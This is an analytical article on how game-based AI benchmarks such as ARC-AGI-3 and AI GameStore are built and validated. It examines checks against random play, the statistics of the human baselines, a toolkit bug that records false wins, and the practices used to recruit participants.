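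The same method can produce variants. Two students from outside the team played 30 of the games and invented a new twist for each. In one game, a mouse collects cheese while a cat patrols a single platform. In the variant, the cat can chase the mouse anywhere but sees only what is in its line of sight, so the player has to think about what the cat knows. The team didn't use these variants in its tests of AI models.

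To check that the rebuilt games resembled the originals, the team asked 25 people to play rebuilt games and then watch clips of the original and of an unrelated game. The players rated the similarity of the mechanics at 85.6 out of 100 for the original and 16.8 for the unrelated game.

### Seven kinds of demand

Three of the researchers independently rated how much each game requires each of seven abilities, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (very much), and then discussed their disagreements. Their first ratings agreed well overall, at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but agreement was only 0.56 for the ability they agreed on least. The table shows the results and how well AI models did on the games that mainly require each ability.

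| Ability | Example | Average demand (0–5) | Games it dominates | Models' score there (% of human median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | Matching tiles by colour | 2.23 | 17 | 15.5 |
| Spatial-temporal coordination | Timing each flap in *Flappy Bird* | 2.04 | 39 | 8.3 |
| Physical reasoning | Aiming a shot in *Angry Birds* | 0.96 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Planning | Choosing the order of pours in a water-sorting puzzle | 0.95 | 4 | 3.6 |
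| World-model learning | Finding out how word blocks change the rules in *Baba Is You* | 0.52 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | Working out what an enemy can see in *Counter-Strike* | 0.50 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Memory | Finding the way with only part of a map in view | 0.20 | 0 | – |

In the other 30 games, no single ability dominates. The collection mostly tests seeing and timing, which ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to keep out of their games. It requires little world-model learning, and the AI models received a description of each game before playing.

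### How people and models did

The team recruited 106 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person played ten randomly assigned games for 120 seconds each and never returned to any of them. Every game had about ten or eleven players. Players could restart a game within the two minutes, so they had some chance to learn from failure.

On scales from 0 to 100, the players gave the games an average of 52.4 for fun and 59.3 for challenge. The team calls the games "moderately fun", which seems fair, but the result is modest for games adapted from some of the best-rated titles in the shops. Rebuilding the games may have removed some of their appeal. The players were also assigned their games, whereas people who review a game in a shop usually chose it themselves. Separating the two effects would require ratings of the originals from the same players.

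The team then tested seven AI models that can read images, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The game paused after every second of play. The model then received recent screenshots, its own notes and the description, and chose keys for each fifth of the next second. It played 120 turns, or two minutes of game time, which usually took at least 20 minutes.

For each game, the team compared the model's score with that of the median human player:

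normalised score = 100 × (model's score / median human score)

It counted any result below 1 as 1 and any result above 10,000 as 10,000. It then took the geometric mean of the 100 results, which is the hundredth root of their product. In these early-2026 results, the best model reached 8.5% of the human median, and the differences among the top six models were not statistically significant.

That figure is a geometric mean, which falls sharply when some results are close to zero, so it doesn't mean the model played every game about a twelfth as well as a person. A model that scored 27% on 65 games and nothing on the other 35 would also get 8.5%, although its ordinary average would be about 18%. The real results were similar. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 of the games and usually scored between 10% and 30% on the rest, though they beat the median person on a few easy ones.

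Slow reactions explain little of the gap between the models and people. On games that need little timing, such as puzzles, the models scored between 5.9% and 8.2%. In the water-sorting game, GPT-5.2 kept trying the same forbidden move, pouring liquid onto a different colour. People made that mistake too, but soon stopped.

*AI GameStore* later tested Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code, Anthropic's software for programming agents. It scored 12.5% on the ten public games, compared with 5.9% for Opus 4.5 in the standard set-up. Both the model and the software had changed, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. The scores are also very uncertain because there were only ten games, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about 2% to 17%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply later in 2026, so neither figure is a reliable guide to current models.

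### Taste, familiarity and two minutes of play

A collection drawn from bestseller lists favours majority tastes. AI GameStore uses charts from 15 countries, including India, Brazil and South Africa, which reduces the bias towards any one culture. The argument also requires only that some people enjoy each game. But the 10,000-review minimum removes games with small followings, and storytelling games, simulations, real-time strategy games and quizzes are underrepresented.

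Players' tastes can also affect the human scores. Gundry and Deterding warn that when researchers make people play a game, differences in taste can be mistaken for differences in ability. A person who dislikes shooting games may not try hard at one. Taking the median score limits the effect of one or two bored players, but it doesn't help if most players dislike the game or have played similar ones for years.

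AI models may know popular games from their training data. Lukas Donkers, the ARC-AGI-3 developer, told Push to Talk that a model could probably play Tetris because it had memorised the strategies, and could perhaps even play a few levels of a cross between Tetris and chess. *AI GameStore* argues that the rebuilt games have their own layouts, controls and levels, which nobody can learn from the title, and that 90 of the 100 games are private. It also acknowledges that no benchmark can rule out help from related games. The high ratings for similarity strengthen the concern about familiarity, since a strategy for the original is more likely to work on a faithful copy. Familiarity wasn't enough for the models to do well in early 2026. In the game based on *Angry Birds*, for example, GPT-5.2 often shot away from the target. If a later model scores well, however, it will be harder to tell how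 much it learned during play.

The two-minute limit is the most serious weakness for a test of learning, because it leaves little time to form a theory of a game, find out that it is wrong and replace it. A person who does well may simply have recognised the kind of game and played it competently from the start. The limit does keep the study cheap and give people and models the same amount of game time, and people make steady progress within it while the models tend to stall. The team acknowledges that its games don't yet test long-term play and plans to add longer and more complex ones.

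## Checking that people can solve a game and chance cannot

A game with hidden rules tests reasoning only if people can finish it, but not by luck. A win isn't evidence of understanding if pressing keys at random often works, nor is an AI agent's failure evidence of a weakness if nobody ever wins. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation used programs to measure the effect of luck and paid people to test whether they could win.

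The July 2025 trial had shown that luck was a problem. In its review of the trial, ARC Prize acknowledged that brute force could beat a few of the games without reasoning. Rudakov and colleagues measured this with a program that took 4,000 random actions in each of the trial's six games. It typically completed three levels of the public games and six of the private ones, while a competition entry built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed five levels of the private games.

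### Random play and recorded solutions

*ARC-AGI-3* first checks automatically that a game loads and runs. A program then plays the game at random for up to 50,000 moves, and it shouldn't complete any level. This catches mistakes such as a level that counts as won as soon as the player bumps into a wall.

The next run lasts 1,000,000 moves, and random play must not complete any level after the first. A third run, also of 1,000,000 moves, covers all the levels and is mainly meant to find software faults, including crashes, invalid screens and rare sequences of actions that leave the game in an inconsistent state. At the engine's target speed of 1,000 frames per second, a million moves of one frame each take about 17 minutes.

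Random play can show that a level is too easy, but it can't show that anyone could win it. To check that a level can be won, developers record known solutions, and a program replays them move by move. The program also replays recorded losses, and every replay must end as the original did.

Replaying one of these recorded solutions is also a quick way to confirm that a new version of a game is still winnable. If the replay fails, somebody has to find out whether the level has become impossible or just needs a different route. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 of the 25 public games on 14 April 2026, but gives only their version codes and doesn't explain what changed.

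A clean run of a million moves is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose an attempt at a level lasts 100 moves, so that the run contains 10,000 attempts. If a random player's true chance of winning is 1 in 10,000 per attempt, the chance of seeing no win at all is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

Without a single win in 10,000 attempts, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true chance is below about 3 in 10,000.

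### The graph of reachable states

The foundation therefore also works out a random player's chances from the structure of the level. A program starts from the level's first state, tries the valid actions and records the state that each one produces. It repeats this from each new state until it has covered the whole level or reached a limit on moves, time or size. If two routes lead to the same state, including anything hidden from the player, the program merges them. The result is a graph with states as points and actions as arrows.

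A standard calculation for random walks then gives the chance of winning from each state. If n actions are available in state s, and the i-th action leads to state sᵢ, then:

P(s) = (P(s₁) + P(s₂) + … + P(sₙ)) / n

P, a random player's chance of winning from a given state, is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For any other state, it is the average of P over the states that could come next. Solving these equations together gives P for the starting state. If a level is too large to map completely, treating all unexplored states as losses gives a lower bound on P, and treating them all as wins gives an upper bound.

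The foundation's limit is that a random player should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Suppose a level has four keys, only one of which is right at each step, and any mistake ends the attempt. If the level takes six steps, a random player wins 1 time in 4,096, which is too often. If it takes seven, the chance falls to 1 in 16,384 and the level passes. Real levels usually allow some mistakes, so they need longer solutions to stay within the limit.

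The limit also makes sense only if attempts end. In a level where the player can keep moving forever and never gets permanently stuck, a random player is certain to win eventually. Many of the games prevent this by limiting the number of moves, as with the bar in LS20.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives a random player's chance of solving the first level of LS20 as exactly 1 in 355, about 28 times the permitted rate. The foundation accepts this higher chance because the first level serves as the tutorial. The level's graph contains three copies of the same pattern because the player has three lives.

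That leniency is hard to reconcile with the first random run, which is meant to rule out accidental wins on every level. If an attempt at LS20's first level lasts fewer than about 140 moves, a random player should average at least one win in 50,000 moves. The foundation seems to have made an exception for opening levels.

All these checks concern a player that chooses moves at random. A program that remembers which states it has visited can do much better without understanding the game. One such program, by Rudakov and colleagues, completed 19 levels in the same 4,000 moves per game.

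### At least two people must finish

In the human test, about ten members of the public try each game, and at least two, working independently, must complete every level the first time they see it. If two people do so, the game is clearly solvable by people. They are unlikely to have succeeded by luck, since they would have to be lucky on at least six levels in a row.

When a game fails, the team first looks at how many people completed each level. A level where many players stop may contain an unclear rule or a sudden jump in difficulty. Staff then watch replays of that level to see where players got stuck, and the developer revises the game. This process can distinguish a level that is hard to work out from one where something important is merely hidden.

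The two-person rule is a low bar, however. If each of ten people has the same chance p of solving a game, the chance that at least two succeed is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹

The second term is the chance that nobody succeeds, and the third is the chance that exactly one person does. The table gives the results for panels of 10 and 14 people. Several public games had panels of 14.

| Share of people who can solve the game | Chance of passing with 10 people | Chance of passing with 14 people |
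|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 15% |
| 10% | 26% | 42% |
| 20% | 62% | 80% |
| 50% | 99% | 99.9% |

A game that only one in five people would solve is therefore more likely to pass than not. The rule is good at excluding impossible games and almost never rejects one that half of people can solve. But a game can meet what the foundation calls an "easy for humans" threshold without being easy for most people.

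Repeated testing makes it even easier to pass. A game that 10% of people can solve has a 26% chance of passing with one panel of ten, but a 46% chance of passing at least once with two panels, even if the revision in between doesn't help more people solve it. Testing more candidates also lets more games pass by luck. Out of 100 games that only one person in twenty can solve, about nine would pass. The foundation tested 414 candidate environments and ended up with 135, although it may have counted revised versions separately and dropped some games for other reasons.

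Panel sizes also varied. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, exactly ten people tested each game, but in the foundation's published results only five of the 25 public games have ten plays. Nineteen have between 11 and 15, and LP85 has 54. Fifteen people finished LP85, well above the required minimum of two. BP35 and SP80, with 14 and 12 plays, had only two solvers each, so either might have failed with a panel of ten.

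### How people did on the public games

The ARC Prize Foundation recorded 342 plays across the 25 public games, and players completed every level in 145 of them (42%). LP85 was harder than most games and accounts for almost a sixth of the plays, but giving each game equal weight raises the average only to 45%. The table shows seven of the games.

| Game | Levels | Plays | Complete solves | Share | Most levels completed by anyone who didn't finish |
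|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R11L | 6 | 10 | 10 | 100% | – |
| CD82 | 6 | 11 | 8 | 73% | 2 |
| TU93 | 9 | 13 | 9 | 69% | 4 |
| LS20 | 7 | 13 | 6 | 46% | 5 |
| FT09 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 3 |
| SP80 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 17% | 5 |
| BP35 | 9 | 14 | 2 | 14% | 8 |

In six of the 25 games, more than half of the players completed every level. Exactly half did so in another four games, and fewer than half did in the remaining 15.

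Many of those players still understood a good deal. In BP35, the game where the piece falls upwards, four people completed eight of the nine levels and three more completed seven. In LF52, four people finished all ten levels and another four stopped at nine. Counting only complete solves treats these players the same as the two people in FT09 who didn't complete any level. In CD82, by contrast, everyone who got past level 2 finished the game, so its main difficulty was evidently working out the basic rules.

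With so few players, the solve rates for single games are very uncertain. For a game solved in 2 of 14 plays, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2% to 43%. For R11L, which was solved in every play, the interval still extends down to 69%. The overall rate of 42% is less uncertain, but the rate on the harder private games is probably lower.

### What "100% solvable" means

The 100% figure is the share of games that people beat, not the share of people who beat them. The ARC Prize Foundation explains, "Every environment was beaten by at least two humans, typically five or more". Both parts of that statement are accurate for the public games, 16 of which had at least five solvers.

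The 100% comes from combining the successes of different people on different games, so it doesn't mean that a typical person solves every game, or even that any one person could. Someone with a 90% chance of solving each public game, far better than the average tester, would have about a 7% chance of solving all 25, assuming that success on one game doesn't affect success on the others.

*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that people can "reliably solve the environments", but a solve rate of 42% on the easier public games doesn't support "reliably".

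The weaker claim has a reasonable defence. Testers had one attempt at each game and several games to get through in a session. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, well short of the 20 minutes allowed, which means many people gave up before time ran out. More of them might have succeeded with more patience or a larger reward. The solve rate covers only one visit and probably understates what people could do.

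On an internet forum, momom2 (*momom2's shortform*) called the foundation's contrast between 100% for people and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. That charge is too strong, because the foundation published the selection rule, but the rule does guarantee the 100% whatever the average person can do. momom2 estimated average human performance at between 40% and 80%, reading the numbers off published graphs with help from Anthropic's Claude. This is a rough guess, but it is closer to a typical person's result than 100% is.

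The same argument had already arisen over ARC-AGI-2, whose 100% human baseline also came from how the foundation selected tasks. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the foundation's own technical paper implies a baseline of about 53%. The leaderboard listed the 100% beside one person's 98% on ARC-AGI-1, which made ARC-AGI-2 look slightly easier for people, though it was harder.

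Under the two-person rule, an AI agent's failure on a game is still informative, because at least two untrained people solved the game. But we can't conclude from the rule that an agent which finishes half the games is worse than an ordinary person, since an ordinary person finishes fewer than half of the public games they try.

### The claim that trivial strategies win every public game

In May 2026, a critic claimed that all 25 public games were "reachable" without any intelligence. If so, the checks against luck would have failed completely. According to the critic, ten games can be beaten with a single action at the start, and another five with a single click once the player has seen what the actions do. Eight take one action repeated 50 to 200 times, such as pressing "down" 129 times in LS20. The last two take at least 30 presses of one key or a more varied run of 50 moves.

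"Reachable" here means that the software reported a win for the whole game. Normal play can't produce most of these wins. One action can complete at most one level, and every public game has at least six. The critic lists DC22 among the games that one click wins, but *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports a human baseline of 578 actions for level 6 of that game, and baselines of at least 300 for nine levels across six games. Level 2 of LS20 requires three turns of the key, so the player has to step off the white cross and back onto it, which is impossible by pressing only "down".

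A software fault probably explains many of the reported wins. The critic found that in 18 of the 25 games, sending a click with empty coordinates caused an error that the foundation's toolkit reported as a win. Sample code in ARC Prize's documentation suggests how such an error could arise. The code substitutes zero for a missing coordinate but passes an empty one on to the next calculation. The critic treated this fault as separate from the one-click wins. However, the search that found several of those wins treated a click as a single action, like a key press, without trying different cells, so it may have triggered the same fault.

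The wins from repeated actions may be losses. LS20 gives the player three lives, each with a limited number of moves, and 129 is three times 43. Repeatedly pressing "down" would use up all three lives and end the game. The toolkit distinguishes a win from a game over, but a program that counted any ending as a win would produce results like these. This is a guess, but it fits the rules of LS20 better than a real win does.

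The critic's agent, which used a very small language model, won only four of the 25 games in its main test. The claim could still be true, because the critic found that the model kept choosing "up" and so missed wins that a click would have given. But a random player won none of the games in 200 moves each. It would have clicked many times, so it should have won some games if one blind click were enough to win several of them. The fault would explain why it didn't, provided that its clicks had real coordinates, as those of the foundation's sample random agent do.

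The reported score of 21.16% for the four wins is also impossible under the official rules. No game can contribute more than 100%, so four wins out of 25 can give at most 16%. Under the formula in *ARC-AGI-3*, a single level can earn at most 132.25%, and four games at 132.25% each would give exactly 21.16%. The critic seems to have scored each whole game as if it were one level.

The software fault may still be there. The critic tested version 0.9.8 of the toolkit, from April 2026. According to the changelog (ARC Prize, 2026), the next version, released on 10 June, only added more detail to error logs. The changelog lists no fix for empty coordinates, and there is no known public reply from the foundation.

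The fault could make an agent's results on a developer's own computer look much better than they are, though it wouldn't make the games easier to solve. It is less likely to affect tests over the internet, because the online interface requires both coordinates to be between 0 and 63. ARC Prize says the foundation's competition runs the same game engine as the local toolkit, but the critic hadn't confirmed whether the fault worked there. Counting the levels an agent completed, rather than trusting the final win signal, would expose a false win in either setting.

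## How human players are recruited and tested

The human solve rates and action counts for ARC-AGI-3 come from members of the public whom the foundation paid to play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Who these players were, what they knew about the games and whose results the foundation left out all affect what it means for an AI agent to match those figures.

Many benchmark reports give too little detail to answer such questions. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports, all from one toolkit for testing models that read images. Only 49 give a human baseline, and only one of those gives the time people were allowed. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) describes a claim that a program had beaten people at classifying images, when it had been compared with only one human annotator. The foundation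 has described its own study in much more detail, so outsiders can judge many of its choices.

### One session in San Francisco

The foundation ran small sessions every Monday, Wednesday and Friday, whereas for ARC-AGI-2 it had tested large groups two to three months apart. Developers could therefore change a game and soon see how new players coped with the change.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested ordinary members of the public. It didn't select them for any skill or training, or control for any particular demographic, and it reports that they varied in age, income, job and level of education. It hasn't said how it recruited them.

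Nobody ever mentions ARC Prize or AI testing to the players. According to the foundation, they get the same prompt as the AI models, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They also learn which controls work in each game, but nobody explains the rules.

The participant then plays candidate games one after another for 90 minutes, getting through about nine on average. They get one attempt at each game, and can restart the current level at any time but can't return to a completed one. After 20 minutes on a game, the participant gets a prompt to finish up, and after 30 minutes the attempt ends. Most of the 414 candidate games were not included in the benchmark.

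Participants receive a fixed fee of $115 to $140 for the session, plus $5 for each game they solve. The fee alone comes to $77 to $93 an hour. The bonus is small by comparison. A participant who tried nine candidate games and solved 42% of them, the rate at which people solved the public games, would earn a bonus of about $20.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports 2,893 attempts and 427.9 hours of play. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and the median successful attempt lasted 8.1 minutes. The paper reports 486 participants, but the foundation's web page about the study reports 458, and neither explains the difference. The other 28 may be people whose sessions the foundation excluded, but this is a guess.

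The number of attempts is also lower than the description of a session suggests. If 486 people each played nine games, there should be about 4,400 attempts, but the actual total is only about six per person, or 53 minutes of recorded play in a 90-minute session. Excluded sessions and attempts too short to count probably explain part of the gap. If they explain all of it, the foundation's filters removed about a third of all attempts.

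### What each control prevents

The most important control is the first-run condition, which allows each participant to see a game only once. Without it, some action counts would come from people who already knew the rules, and would measure how well they remembered a game rather than how quickly they learned it.

However, the condition covers only the individual game, so participants can still learn the format as they play. By the ninth game, a participant knows that the arrow keys usually move something, that the first level is easy and that a shrinking bar may be a limit on moves. *ARC-AGI-3* compares its test of AI models to a person walking into the testing centre for the first time with no knowledge of the benchmark, but that describes only the participant's first game. Practice with the format would reduce the number of actions people need later in the session, while tiredness could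 increase it. Cowley and colleagues suggest giving each participant the tasks in a random order, so that these effects don't always fall on the same tasks. The foundation hasn't described how it ordered the games.

Level restarts cause a smaller problem. Some participants restarted a level after working out how to solve it, so they could finish in fewer moves. This helps them only if the foundation ignores the moves they made before restarting. Its scoring rules refer to the total number of actions on first exposure, which suggests that it counts those moves too, in which case restarting only makes a player look less efficient.

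If people and models get the same instructions, better hints can't explain a difference in their results. The wording can't have been completely identical, because the models' prompt also explains how to format a reply. The instructions don't tell either side to use few actions, even though the benchmark scores players on that. But a company can read the scoring rules and train its model to use fewer actions, while a participant who doesn't know what the test is for can't prepare in this way.

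The foundation hid the purpose of the test so that people would play normally. People who knew their results would be compared with an AI system's might try unusually hard, or read about ARC-AGI and practise beforehand. Even so, three of the games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, had been online since July 2025, so anyone the foundation tested on them after that date could already have played them at home.

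Testing people in person prevents them from asking a chatbot for help, sharing solutions with a friend or watching television while they play. Cowley and colleagues warn that people in online experiments are more likely to be distracted, but note that many classic psychology experiments give the same results online if researchers screen out careless participants. A testing centre can also give everyone the same equipment. At home, one person may play on a large monitor and another on an old laptop, which matters when the board has 4,096 small cells.

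An attempt also has to include more than 30 actions and last less than 30 minutes. The action minimum excludes people who clicked a few times and left, since counting them would make the game look harder than it is. But it also excludes someone who was baffled by the opening screen and gave up after 25 moves, even though working out how to begin is part of what the games test. Taken literally, the time limit excludes people who were still trying when time ran out. Both limits would therefore raise the reported solve rate.

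These limits didn't remove every poor result. In KA59, three of the ten players on record never completed a level.

### How pay and exclusions can shift the baseline

The foundation also excluded the few participants who rushed through the games and skipped the harder ones. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes this behavior to a misunderstanding of the payment scheme.

These people may have understood the payment scheme perfectly well. An average player has a 42% chance of earning $5 on a new game, which is worth about $2.10 on average and takes about nine minutes. Suppose a player who is stuck has a 20% chance of solving the current game in another nine minutes. Staying is then worth only $1 on average, so anyone who wants the largest possible bonus should leave hard games early and look for easy ones. Someone who just wants to get through the session can click around aimlessly and lose only about $20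 in bonuses, because the fixed fee doesn't depend on the results.

The foundation probably excluded only the most obvious cases. Others may have left a hard game a few minutes early for the same reason, and their results still count. The bonus could therefore make hard games look harder than they are. It may also affect the action counts on later levels. If slow players are more likely to leave, mostly quick players will reach those levels, and an AI agent will face a stricter standard.

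The lack of any reward for using few actions has the opposite effect. Pressing a key takes a fraction of a second and carries no penalty, so it often makes more sense to try something than to think first. A participant might press a key ten times when three careful presses would have been enough. If the foundation had paid people to use fewer actions, they probably would have, and AI agents would have had a harder target to beat.

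Excluding players who failed a game raises its solve rate. If four of 12 people solve a game, the rate is 33%. If the foundation then excludes two of the eight who failed, the rate rises to 40%, even though nobody played better. The effect on action counts is harder to predict. People who skip hard games rarely reach the later levels, so removing them barely changes the action counts for those levels. On easy games, they may have been faster or more careless than others, so removing them could raise or lower the counts.

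It is reasonable to exclude people who barely tried, since their results are weak evidence of ability. But researchers need a fixed definition of "barely tried", preferably written down before they see the results. The foundation describes the behaviour it objected to, but doesn't give the exact rule or the number of people it excluded. Publishing the results with and without those people would show how much the decision mattered.

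Asking participants why they stopped would also have helped. Unsuccessful attempts that ended before the 20-minute mark lasted a median of 4.7 minutes. The players may have been confused, bored or hoping for an easier game, and each reason would suggest something different about the game's difficulty. Cowley and colleagues recommend collecting such information, along with participants' ratings of how demanding a task was.

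### Why the 2025 web players didn't count

At least 1,200 volunteers played the early games on the web in 2025, far more than took part in San Francisco. ARC Prize didn't use the volunteers' results for official scoring because some may have practised anonymously before logging in. It counted only each player's first recorded run.

Repeat play was common. The 1,200 players started or completed more than 3,900 plays across three games. If each player had tried every game once, there would have been only 3,600 plays, so at least 300 or so must have been repeats. The foundation could discard the repeats it knew about, but not those that players made before logging in.

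If people secretly practised before the test, they would need fewer actions, and an AI agent would have to match a practised person on its own first try. Testing more people wouldn't fix this. If a fifth of them had practised, even a sample of 100,000 would give a very precise estimate of first-try action counts that was too low.

For the official baseline, the foundation planned a controlled study with more than 200 participants, and eventually tested more than twice that many.

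### Recruitment in AutumnBench and Learn2Play Bench

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 English speakers for AutumnBench through Prolific, which the AI GameStore team also used for its smaller study. Each person worked on five problems of the same type, such as predicting a hidden part of the screen or planning a route to a given arrangement. The study needed 20 attempts at each of its 129 problems, or 2,580 in total.

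AutumnBench excluded people who were colour-blind or who failed attention or comprehension checks. The comprehension check works because participants get a tutorial explaining the type of task, and someone who misunderstood it can't give a useful result. ARC-AGI-3 couldn't use the same check, since a player who doesn't understand what to do may be failing the test itself.

The foundation's accounts of ARC-AGI-3 don't mention screening players for colour-blindness, although the games use up to 16 colours. A person who can't tell red from green may miss a rule that depends on the difference, and the result would look like a failure of reasoning. An AI model can avoid this problem by receiving each colour as a number.

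Human scores on AutumnBench varied widely even after screening. Warrier and colleagues think that this often reflected differences in effort rather than ability, and they used a high percentile of the scores as their human reference. For people, the game also ran at three to eight frames per second and continued if they did nothing, while the models had unlimited time for each step. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this difference in timing because nothing moves between turns.

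*Learn2Play Bench* measures how much players improve when they play the same game repeatedly, so it does not limit them to a single attempt. Its 20 games are entirely in text, and players know the goal and the available actions from the start but not the hidden rules. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. They were paid to take part, with extra rewards for the highest scores.

A prize for the best scores encourages strong players to keep experimenting, but gives players who have fallen far behind little reason to continue. In *Model Auditor*, players probe a machine with hidden rules and then predict its output. Even the two best human players stopped probing, making 40 and 17 probes in the first of five rounds and none in the last. The counts don't show whether they lost interest, felt confident or became frustrated.

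The students also couldn't use code or AI tools. Some agents could write and run programs, and in *Model Auditor* one used a program to solve for the machine's hidden rule. The results for that game therefore compare unaided students with an agent that could run programs.

The table compares the three studies.

| | ARC-AGI-3 | AutumnBench | Learn2Play Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 458 or 486 members of the public | 517 English speakers | College students |
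| People per task | 10 to 15 for most public games | 20 per problem | 21 to 30 per game |
| Setting | Testing centre in San Francisco | Online, through Prolific | Same text interface as the agents |
| Pay | $115–$140, plus $5 per solved game | Paid work through Prolific | Payment, plus rewards for top scores |
| Time | 90-minute session, with limits of 20 minutes (soft) and 30 minutes (hard) per game | No set limit on exploring, but the game keeps moving | Limited by the number of rounds |
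| Instructions | Win the game; which controls work | Tutorial on the interface and type of task | Goal and list of available actions |
| Attempts | One per game, with level restarts | Five problems each, with free restarts while exploring | Five or ten scored rounds per game |
| Exclusions | People who skipped through games; attempts of 30 actions or fewer | Colour-blind people; failed attention or comprehension checks | Players who didn't complete the first round |

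ARC-AGI-3 has the strictest supervision but the fewest people per task. The other two studies are also less representative of the public, because Prolific's users have chosen to do online studies for money, and college students are mostly young and used to taking tests.

### ARC-AGI-3 against a reporting checklist

Kevin Wei and colleagues published recommendations and a checklist for human baselines in 2025. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) draws on that work in a shorter standard for reporting tests of AI models. It was written for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but much of it applies to other tests. Under the standard, a report on a human baseline should describe the participants and how researchers recruited them, give results with a measure of uncertainty, and explain the conditions under which people worked. The standard covers only reporting,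 so a badly designed study could still meet it.

**Sampling.** McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited, including anything likely to bias the sample. The foundation states that it tested members of the public without special training, all in San Francisco. It only partly meets this item because it gives two different totals for the number of participants and doesn't explain how it recruited them.

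**Sample size.** ARC-AGI-3's human study had nearly 500 participants, which is large by the standards of AI benchmarks. AutumnBench and the H-ARC study of ARC-AGI-1 had more, with 1,729 in H-ARC, though the foundation believes its own study is the largest of its kind. The sample for each ARC-AGI-3 game is small, averaging about 21 attempts. McCaslin and colleagues say that researchers should ideally calculate the sample size they need in advance. Estimating a game's solve rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 people if the true rate is near 50%. For all 135 games, that would mean about 13,000 attempts instead of 2,893.

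The foundation also used the same people to choose the games and to measure human performance on them, which makes the hardest games look easier than they are. Suppose only 10% of people can solve a game. Most panels of ten would include fewer than two solvers, and the foundation would reject the game. Panels with at least two solvers would average 2.3, so if the game were accepted, it would appear to have a solve rate of 23%. For a game that half of people can solve, the error is less than one percentage point. Testing each accepted game again with new people would remove the bias. Cowley and colleagues praise an object-recognition study that did something similar by checking its images in a separate pilot.

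A full report should include an estimate of how much the human figures might change with different participants. The foundation gives a single human action count for each level, and for some levels that count depends on very few people. For example, only two players finished the last level of BP35.

A simple formula shows how little a few players can tell us. If *n* randomly chosen people complete a level, the chance that the true median for all such people lies somewhere between the fastest and the slowest of them is:

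1 − 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

The range from the fastest to the slowest of *n* people misses the true median only if all of them are faster than the median or all are slower, and each of these outcomes has a probability of (1/2)ⁿ. The range therefore has only a 50% chance of containing the median with two people and a 97% chance with six, but even then it may be very wide. On the first level of LS20, for instance, six recorded players took between 13 and 39 actions, so an agent that needed 25 could be quicker or slower than the typical person who finishes the game.

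These errors affect the overall score less than the scores for single levels, because some of them cancel out when the benchmark averages over many games. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every game, such as the lack of a reward for saving moves.

McCaslin and colleagues want reports to disclose any important differences between the human test and the AI test. The foundation emphasises that people and models had the same information, and explains that the official test gives models no tools. It says less about how playing nine games in a row might help or tire people.

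The foundation's reporting is strongest on effort. It lists the pay, the time limits and the time people spent, and it mentions that some of them made little effort. The main omission is the number of participants excluded. McCaslin and colleagues point out that poor motivation can make the human baseline artificially low. In their field, that would exaggerate the danger from a model, and on ARC-AGI-3 it would make a model look closer to human ability than it is.

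The foundation has published 342 step-by-step recordings covering all 25 public games, which is more than McCaslin and colleagues require for a baseline. Anyone can use them to recalculate the solve rates, look for players who gave up early or try a different way of choosing the human reference. The recordings cover only about an eighth of all attempts. The rest come from private games or from candidates that the foundation rejected. Official scores depend on the private games, but releasing recordings of those games would give away the solutions, so outsiders have to trust the foundation's human results for them.

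### Can people in one city stand for people in general?

Two solvers from anywhere are enough to support the claim that people can solve every game, so the choice of city hardly matters for that claim. What the foundation calls a "small uncontrolled panel" can supply the solvers.

A claim about how well people usually do needs a more representative sample, because these participants were probably better than average at the tasks. San Francisco has many graduates and software workers, and people there may be more used to puzzles and video games than people elsewhere. Participants also had to be free for 90 minutes and willing to spend that time on an unspecified task, which probably excluded many people who are ill, very old or unable to get away from work.

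Occupation may matter less than expected, since the foundation found no clear link between people's jobs and their performance in its ARC-AGI-2 study. But the study can't show how participants differed from people who stayed away, because everyone in it had chosen to attend a paid session. The gap of more than thirty points between the two testers and the online workers on ARC-AGI-1 shows how much a "human" score can depend on who takes the test.

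Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, argue that researchers should test large samples of people and report the full range of their responses. They gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks, each of which had one official answer per question. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, which asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed less often than random guessing would have. Many of these questions were matters of judgment, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the game determines whether a player has won. Still, the results show that benchmark designers can be wrong about how people will answer, so testing even an imperfect sample of people is better than testing none.

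Ying and colleagues' advice applies mainly to benchmarks that test whether a machine thinks in a *human-like* way, with similar doubts and mistakes. They distinguish this from *human-level* performance, which only requires doing as well as people do and is what ARC-AGI-3 tests. They say their recommendations may not apply in the same way to ARC-AGI, which they describe as measuring reasoning at the level of the best human experts. That description doesn't fit ARC-AGI-3, whose participants were ordinary members of the public. Because the benchmark uses these participants as its reference, it matters a great deal how well they represent the public.

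Researchers could check whether the results hold elsewhere by repeating the study of the public games in other cities and countries, although they would now have to exclude anyone who had already played them online. The private games are harder to test widely because every new site increases the risk of a leak. Testing at a single supervised centre keeps these games secret but narrows the sample.

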